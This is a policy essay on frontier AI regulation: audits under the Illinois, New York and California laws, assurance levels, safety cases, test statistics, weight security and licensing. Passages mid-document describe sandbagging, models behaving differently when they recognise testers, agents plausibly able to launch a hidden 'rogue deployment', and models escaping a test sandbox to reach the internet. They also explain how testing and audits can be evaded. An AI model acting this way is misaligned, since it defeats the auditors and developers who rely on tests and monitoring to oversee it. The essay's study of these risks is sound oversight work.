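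New York's legislature initially passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but dropped the requirement after months of negotiation that, according to NYU Stern, the industry heavily influenced. Illinois kept an audit requirement in its law. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds the three laws otherwise mostly similar. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and impose their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

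| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a statement with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

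All three shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These laws use the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act, so they too would cover the hypothetical model only after the extra reinforcement learning. If its developer earned $550 million of its $900 million in the latest year, it would also count as large and need an audit in Illinois. The start-up with almost no sales would again be exempt.

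### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

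The Illinois act requires an audit of the developer's compliance with "this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, public reports about new models and summaries of the risks of internal use. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported an incident within 72 hours, unless the developer promised to do so in its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

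The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and the chance that a model used internally will evade oversight. Because the act doesn't say how good any of this must be, NYU Stern calls the audit relatively modest, and the invented developer's 200-question test would probably pass.

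Two provisions might take an auditor further. One requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The other, in the same section, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer announced that its model gave novices no meaningful help with pathogens, an auditor checking compliance with the section would have reason to ask for supporting evidence, which is close to evaluation. Whether auditors read their task so broadly will depend on who hires them and what the attorney general expects.

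Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can be penalised for skipping the audit, breaking its own framework or failing to publish a required document. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2% of the hypothetical developer's revenue that year and perhaps no more than the cost of a thorough audit. As with New York City's bias audits, a company could save money by not complying, though a frontier developer that refused an audit would attract far more attention than an employer that didn't post its audit results.

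NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another technology trade group opposed the bill as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, settled methods or recognised safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. NYU Stern calls the opponents' argument weak, since auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the requirement will create demand for them. That seems right about the supply of auditors but is less convincing about standards, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but licensing wouldn't establish what counts as a good enough test.

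### An audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such an audit should work. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, which promotes frontier auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor. Some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing models and could gain from compulsory audits.

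Brundage and colleagues want the audit to cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines only one model can miss dangers elsewhere. Suppose the developer of the invented model offers its public chatbot for audit. The chatbot has strong filters, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. But the company's engineers use a version that has no filters and can access the company's code, and a large customer has a version with different safeguards. The weights of all three are stored on a badly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model with no filters at all, so the auditor would learn very little about the risk from the company by examining only the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

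Illinois auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Banks and merging companies have similar arrangements for confidential files, but a ban on notes would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's reasoning.

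In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Someone who sat in the release meeting can say whether anyone raised an objection that the minutes leave out.

The auditor then gathers evidence, which for the invented developer might mean repeating a sample of the company's pathogen tests, trying to break through the safeguards, and comparing the release checklist with the decision records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to write down their questions and pass marks before seeing results. Otherwise an auditor might, perhaps unintentionally, settle on a standard that the model happened to meet. If the company refuses access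 without a good reason, the auditor should draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Before the findings become final, the company can correct factual errors and fix problems. Early fixes are good for safety, but a report written afterwards may make the company look better than it was when the auditor examined it. The Illinois act partly guards against this by requiring auditors to describe and explain material deviations from the section's requirements. Where there are deviations, the auditor must also recommend improvements, but the act does not require the developer to adopt them.

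Last, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it cut and why. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act gives them no right to the full report, although investigators could presumably obtain it. This looks like a mistake, because officials could keep confidential the information that would be dangerous to publish.

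Publication is already contested in voluntary assessments. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may also become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege before the first audit. This is sensible advice for a client, but it suggests that some companies will try to keep the most useful findings out of the report.

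### What each level of access can establish

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor must take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters off; a few documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
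| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; departures from stated policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | Weights of all models; training data; any record or employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
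| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor who can only query a model from outside can prove that it is dangerous, by getting it to do something dangerous, but can't prove that it is safe. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, it may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Turning the filter off shows which explanation is right and what a user could get if the safeguards failed.

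A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who can study the model's internal activity, or train it a little further, has a better chance of finding an ability that its answers do not show. Access to the model does not reveal how the company behaves, so the auditor also needs records and interviews, which can establish whether the safety team saw the test results before release and whether anyone overruled the team.

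At the third level, auditors check how the company used its chips to look for undisclosed models, which the weights and test results of known models would not reveal. The invented developer has 20,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the company's records account for only 2.1 × 10²⁶, the missing 4 × 10²⁵ would be enough to train the original model again in secret. But if the chips ran at only 33% utilisation, no operations are missing. To tell which is true, the auditor would need detailed logs and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

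Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might become practical in early 2027 with heavy investment, and that the fourth was infeasible for the time being. Audits are limited more by shortages of qualified people, secure ways to share secrets, and agreed methods than by money. A $1 million audit would cost the hypothetical developer 0.05% of the roughly $2 billion it spends each year.

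The Illinois audit does not fit neatly on this scale. Like a second-level audit, it involves extensive access to a company's records, but the act contains no mention of model testing, so an auditor could probably complete the audit without querying the model.

### Assessments so far

Before 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies often described the evaluators' work vaguely or did not name them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In both cases, the reviewers examined the developer's own account of the risk, which is closer to judging adequacy than to testing a model from scratch.

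In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). METR also received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

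The finding is cautiously worded, with "plausibly", and the exercise was nearer to the first assurance level than the third because it lasted only a month and depended on what four companies chose to share. But the finding concerned internal use, which a test of a released chatbot would have missed. It also looks more credible in hindsight. Forlini reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The incident showed models getting past controls that their developer had relied on, though it was not a rogue deployment of the kind METR described.

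METR was also able to state, as few evaluators can, that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. A redacted report is much more useful to readers when the auditor, and not only the company, vouches for the redactions.

Companies have since promised deeper access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice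 of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Deeper access matters partly because auditors cannot fully trust what a model does in a test. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported an experiment in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company.

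The effects were small on average, and the experiment does not show that any model concealed a dangerous ability. Their direction still matters for auditors, because people who test models for safety look a lot like people who work at AI companies, and a model that is more careful with them will seem safer than it is with everyone else.

Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so an auditor who reads the chain of thought may find no sign that the model has changed its behaviour. He says the field does not really know how to solve this.

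One partial remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, with realistic traffic and no sign of who is asking. Chiodo suggests also sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't "think" anyone is looking, which in practice means studying real conversations. Steinhardt is unconvinced, because random samples of past use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Real conversations can show whether the model behaves as well in use as it did in the test, but very few will involve someone trying to make a weapon, so auditors still have to stage the worst cases.

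The developer can also distort a test. If its staff see the auditor's questions, they can train the next version on them, and it will score well without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues propose that tests run in secure environments the developer can't observe, and that the developer commit not to keep the questions or train on them. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce one, it was probably trained on the test.

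### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

A model can also fail a test without deliberately underperforming, because the tester lacks skill in elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. The invented model might be unable to plan a cyberattack in a single reply but able to do it with a code editor, several hours and permission to retry. An auditor who asked one question at a time would record that the ability was absent. Retries alone can make a large difference. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has about an 82% chance of failing ten in a row, but an attacker can keep trying for as long as the account stays open.

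This is why the wording of a conclusion matters. Brundage and colleagues give an example suited to the lowest level, in which auditors found no evidence during a three-week evaluation with outside queries that a system could "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This wording gives both the result of the search and its extent. Three weeks of queries could not support the much stronger claim that the system cannot assist with cyberattacks.

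Auditors can search more thoroughly by testing versions without safeguards, connecting the model to the tools that attackers would use, and bringing in specialists. An expert in computer security may know little about pathogens, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. Chiodo proposes that the audit team match the development team role for role. Few organisations could staff such a team today, particularly because developers want to hire the same people.

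### Findings that go out of date

After METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A yearly audit could easily come after people had been using all three for months.

Changes to a single model's tools, filters or standing instructions matter too. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without inviting evaluators back.

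They propose checking different things at different intervals. A company's safety culture and chain of command change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should each prompt a separate review, and software should continuously monitor the deployed system for changes in behaviour. On this view, the yearly Illinois audit is reasonable for checking whether a company has followed its procedures, but much too infrequent to establish what its newest model can do. The act does require a public report with each new or substantially modified model, but developers write these reports themselves.

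Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and lapse when any of them changes materially. Information-security certificates already work somewhat like this, but for AI there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. If every adjustment cancelled a finding, auditors would never finish. If the threshold were high, developers could stay below it through successive small updates, the same loophole as in a model registry. The Illinois act leaves the decision to the developer, whose framework must explain how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A compliance auditor can check whether the company followed its own rule, but the act provides no standard for judging whether the rule is too lax.

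## What must be shown before deployment: safety, security and ethics

Whether a developer may release a system depends on how an auditor's findings compare with a standard. That standard must specify what counts as proof, who must supply it and how much doubt can remain.

### The burden of proof

Suppose testers spend two months on the 400-billion-parameter model and can't agree whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Whether the developer can release the model on this evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't release it if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but can release it the next day if the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

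Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, while emergency powers usually put it on the government. Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic has a similar condition. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

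The developer is better placed to carry the burden of proof, because it holds the model, the records and most of the expertise. But nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, so a regulator that demanded certainty would block every release.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Aerospace, carmaking and other industries have used it since.

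A safety case has three elements: claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that links what someone knows or assumes to the claim. Arguments are needed because test results prove little by themselves. For example, a model's refusal of 5,000 dangerous requests is good evidence of how it would respond to criminals only if the requests resemble what criminals would try.

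The developer of the invented model might claim that, over the next six months, its chatbot will not significantly help a novice make a pathogen that could kill thousands. The simplest way to support this would be to argue that the model doesn't know enough to help, which is called an inability argument. That is hard to argue when the model answers 91% of a set of pathogen questions correctly, so the developer relies on its safeguards instead.

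| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters block dangerous requests | A novice can reach only the filtered chatbot | 30,000 test requests without a dangerous answer; 500 hours of expert attacks | Someone may find a method the experts missed |
| Thieves can't get the weights | A thief could run the model without filters | Simulated break-ins; access records | Spies may be more skilled than the testers |
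| Staff quickly catch anyone who gets past the filters | Making a pathogen takes months, so brief help is not enough | Drills in which staff found planted misuse within 48 hours | A user could copy full instructions in an afternoon |

The last row shows the benefit of writing the argument down. Even if the drills went perfectly, a reviewer can see that the claim depends on a doubtful assumption about how long a user needs the chatbot.

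Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. These cases rest on tests of a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. In their hypothetical example, the developer has to show how it controlled each danger during development, at deployment and afterwards. It would have to say, for instance, whether it removed pathogen research from the training data and, if not, explain why.

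A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. It can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the method was designed for mature technologies and is less useful when dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

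One proposed remedy is a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason not to rely on risk cases alone, but not much of a reason against having a regulator commission one to check the developer's argument.

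Some risk remains even after a good safety case. In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. If the developer is the risk owner, it accepts a danger on behalf of millions of people who have no say. This is one of the better arguments for leaving the final decision to a public authority.

### How much clean tests can prove

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of giving a dangerous answer in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is less than 5%, a tester who sees no failures can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Solving for the limit gives a simple rule:

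(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with exactly one failure.

This may still not be enough. If users make a million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives them 100 dangerous answers. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation rules are far stricter, stating that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by test flights alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

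Aircraft makers can estimate the chance that a plane's backups all fail by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. If a plane can land with either of two such systems, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 2.5 billion. A chatbot's developer can't safely do the same with two filters, because one trick may defeat both. For example, language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a request in such a language might get past both filters.

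The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If a tester produced the 30,000 requests by rewording 300 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the limit would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Attackers violate the assumption even more, because they search for a request that works rather than picking requests at random, and then reuse it or post it online. A flaw triggered by one phrasing in 100,000 would probably not appear in the test, but anyone who knew the phrasing could exploit it nearly every time. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from several leading companies.

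The way a model is used also changes, and trials of it as a chatbot give little information about the same model once it can run laboratory software. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations, which would at least make evidence from an older model more relevant to its successor.

A regulator can allow for some of this doubt by setting a stricter limit than it needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a margin that covers abilities testers failed to draw out, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often leave the margin out.

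*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for safety-critical uses: judge a system by the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the model has passed 1,000 trials without a failure. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so the developer would not get approval. The rule gives developers a reason to test more, since extra trials narrow the interval, but it cannot correct for trials that were unlike real use.

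### How much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, someone must still decide whether to accept it. Regulators in other industries often set a fixed probability. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must take further precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

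Another standard is that a new system should add no risk to what already exists. European transport regulation uses a version of this, and many AI developers measure "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the danger can double after about eight releases, even though each increase looks small.

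*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that reserves its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from rival companies could each escape that category because the other exists. The July text partly avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available elsewhere only if the source is not a general-purpose model.

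The July text adds a third standard for the largest developers. Licensed verifiers would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

These standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose officials somehow had reliable risk figures for the invented model and a second model, and set a fixed limit of a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack.

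| | Invented model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an attack each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Deaths in such an attack | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 5 |
| Lives saved per year by better medical advice | 500 | 3 |
| Fixed limit | Fails | Passes |
| No added risk over books and search engines | Fails | Fails |
| No added risk over an equally dangerous rival | Passes | Passes |
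| Benefits outweigh risk | Passes | Fails |

The fixed limit doesn't account for how many people would die or how many the model would save. Weighing benefits against risk accounts for both, but it can permit carelessness. Suppose a filter costing $100,000 a year would halve the invented model's risk. The nuclear industry's rule would almost certainly require the filter, but the benefits test would not, because the 500 lives saved already outweigh the one expected death.

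The benefits test also has practical problems. A developer can produce plenty of evidence about benefits, but the figures for rare catastrophes are mostly guesses. The July text leaves unclear whether a developer can count benefits that existing models already provide. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. A better rule might combine the standards by setting a limit on risk that no benefit can excuse and requiring reasonable precautions below it.

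Most developers rely on capability thresholds instead of stating a probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that such a threshold still contains a less visible judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

### Protecting the weights

Filters are useless against someone who has stolen a model's weights, so developers must also show that the weights are secure. The most widely used scale for this comes from a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It grades developers by which attackers they could probably stop.

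| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5. The EU's code calls for developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state groups, which corresponds roughly to level 3. The July text would require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but doesn't set a level.

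Large weights are easier to protect because they take longer to copy over a network. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. If the company limits unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee from taking the weights out of the building on a disk.

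An assessor can test these defences by hiring people to break in, giving one of them an ordinary employee's access, and checking whether the alarms go off. This can prove that the defences are inadequate, but a failed break-in shows only that they withstood that team, with its budget and deadline, so a small team of consultants cannot confirm level 5. The grade can also go out of date without any change at the company, because better AI tools can make amateur hackers as capable as professionals.

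A company should choose its target level according to how dangerous the model is. Feakins and colleagues compare this with "safety integrity levels" in engineering, where a risk assessment determines how reliable a protective system must be. Those levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas frontier developers set their own.

### Resistance to misuse

Resistance to misuse has no scale as widely accepted as RAND's. Testers can report the share of attacks that succeed, but this depends heavily on who is attacking. The hours skilled people need to find a reliable way past the safeguards are more informative, especially if testers also report which tools those people used and whether they knew how the filters worked.

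The test should also count the harmless requests that the system refuses, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. Suppose users ask 10 million harmless biology questions a month and 1,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 990 dangerous questions and 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked questions will be dangerous. A regulator that looked only at the dangerous questions would push developers towards filters that make the model much less useful to doctors and students.

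Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that current "unlearning" methods suppress this knowledge in most situations, but determined users can recover it with clever prompts or further training. A safety case that relies on unlearning should therefore include attempts to reverse it.

### Making ethics checkable

A licensing authority can test for specific things, such as discrimination and advance notice to applicants, but not for whether a system is "ethical". The hiring tool's developer can supply impact ratios and the results of name-swapping experiments as evidence about discrimination. An inspector can read the notice that applicants receive and check that it arrives before the decision.

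Human review is harder to check because a reviewer who approves everything leaves much the same records as a careful one. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector could also test the reviewer by secretly adding 100 plainly wrong rejections to the queue. If the reviewer corrects only four, the review provides little protection against the system's errors.

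Article 27 of the AI Act also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority of the results, but they do not need its approval.

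The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that used the hiring tool would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain that used it on a hundred times as many applicants normally would not. It is hard to see why applicants' rights should depend on the type of employer. The postponement of the high-risk duties also applies to Article 27.

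These checks don't establish how large a gap between men and women is tolerable, or whether software should screen job applicants at all. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and other harms to rights are difficult to express as a probability and a severity, which makes them easy to overlook in a calculation dominated by catastrophes. They also find that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused.

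One way to keep such harms from being overlooked is to prevent strengths in other areas from offsetting them. Under Saparning's proposal, a system is scored on risk, alignment, effects on third parties (including discrimination), human control and auditability, and must reach the minimum on every one, so excellent security could not make up for discrimination. Assigning the scores would still involve many of the value judgements, and a scale from 0 to 100 for something like alignment suggests more precision than anyone can currently achieve.

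### The danger of official control over speech

A government that can withhold permission on ethical grounds could use that power to control what models say about politics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The American order is much weaker because companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but it shows that officials in a democracy also have views about which answers are biased.

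Making the requirement measurable doesn't remove this danger. Under a Chinese technical standard issued in 2024, companies assemble questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. An inspector can check this refusal rate as easily as an impact ratio.

The usual reply is that ethical conditions can govern how a system treats people without restricting the opinions it expresses. This works well for the hiring tool. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has acted against her, and a regulator can forbid that without taking a position on what a chatbot should say about feminism. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado shows that companies may bring free-speech claims even in such cases, but the case for regulation is strong.

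The reply is much less convincing for the 400-billion-parameter model, whose main product is text. Even a ban on instructions for making pathogens restricts content, although legislators can define it narrowly by the physical harm it prevents. A condition that the model be "fair" or "balanced" has no such limit. It is safer to attach ethical conditions to particular uses, write them into statute and let developers appeal to a court. This would let companies choose their models' values, which is not neutral either, but a user who dislikes one company's model can usually choose another.

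### Conformity assessment in the EU

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes many of these demands part of a conformity assessment that the developer must complete before sale. The hiring tool's developer would have to show that it has managed the tool's risks, examined the training data for bias, and made the tool accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The tool must also keep logs and allow effective human oversight. The technical file must include the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant to be used on.

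The developer of the hiring tool assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality-management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. No outsider has to look at the file before the tool goes on sale, though the authorities can demand it later. The same procedure applies to most of the other uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring and exam marking.

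An independent body must assess an AI system in two main situations. If the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent body's approval, that body also checks the AI requirements. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, the developer may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications covering the requirements. Otherwise, an independent body that a national government has approved must do the assessment.

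Saparning criticises conformity assessment as "document-based and episodic". Calling it episodic is too strong, because the Act also requires monitoring after sale and a new assessment after a substantial change. But the criticism that it is document-based is fair for the hiring tool, whose developer could pass by writing a persuasive file about a mediocre product.

Technical standards should make such a file harder to write. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard could specify how to measure it. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management,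 reached public consultation only that October. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

If the standards are still incomplete when those duties begin, the developer of a face-recognition system will need an outside assessor, but the developer of the hiring tool will decide for itself what "appropriate" means and certify its own compliance.

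## Granting, conditioning and withdrawing a deployment licence

EU law allows the developer of the hiring tool to self-certify it and decide whether to start selling it, whereas under a deployment licence an official makes that decision.

### Company, training run, model or use

A company licence, the type Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in their 2023 outline, resembles a banking licence. The authority examines the developer's security, finances and management, and withdrawing the licence stops everything the company makes. This penalty is so large that an official worried about one feature of one chatbot will hesitate to impose it on a company whose models thousands of other businesses depend on.

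A government could also license each training run. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argues that rules about deployment alone may miss dangers that arise during training, such as the theft of a model from a badly protected computing cluster. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in them and another to deploy it. A simpler system would have only a deployment licence, which a developer could get only if it had trained the model securely. That would reduce paperwork, but refusing a licence doesn't help much if someone has already stolen the model.

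A model licence covers one finished model in the form the authority reviewed, while a use licence covers a purpose, such as screening job applicants.

ControlAI, which wants the United States to prohibit superintelligent AI, combines several of these types in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It proposes three licences: one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, one to run a data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and one to build an application on a licensed model.

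The 400-billion-parameter model would need a training licence. Its developer's 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the data centre would need a licence too. So would any data centre with just over 100 of these chips, although it would take about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. Many universities and ordinary companies would therefore have to apply even though they could not train a frontier model on their own. A developer might split a training run among such sites, but regulators could watch for that more cheaply with a register.

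The hiring tool's vendor would need an application licence and have to declare that the tool is for hiring. ControlAI wants this licence partly to stop developers getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others. Applications that closely resemble approved ones would get automatic approval unless they made the model significantly more capable. The scheme couldn't work without this shortcut, because so many companies build products on the same few models.

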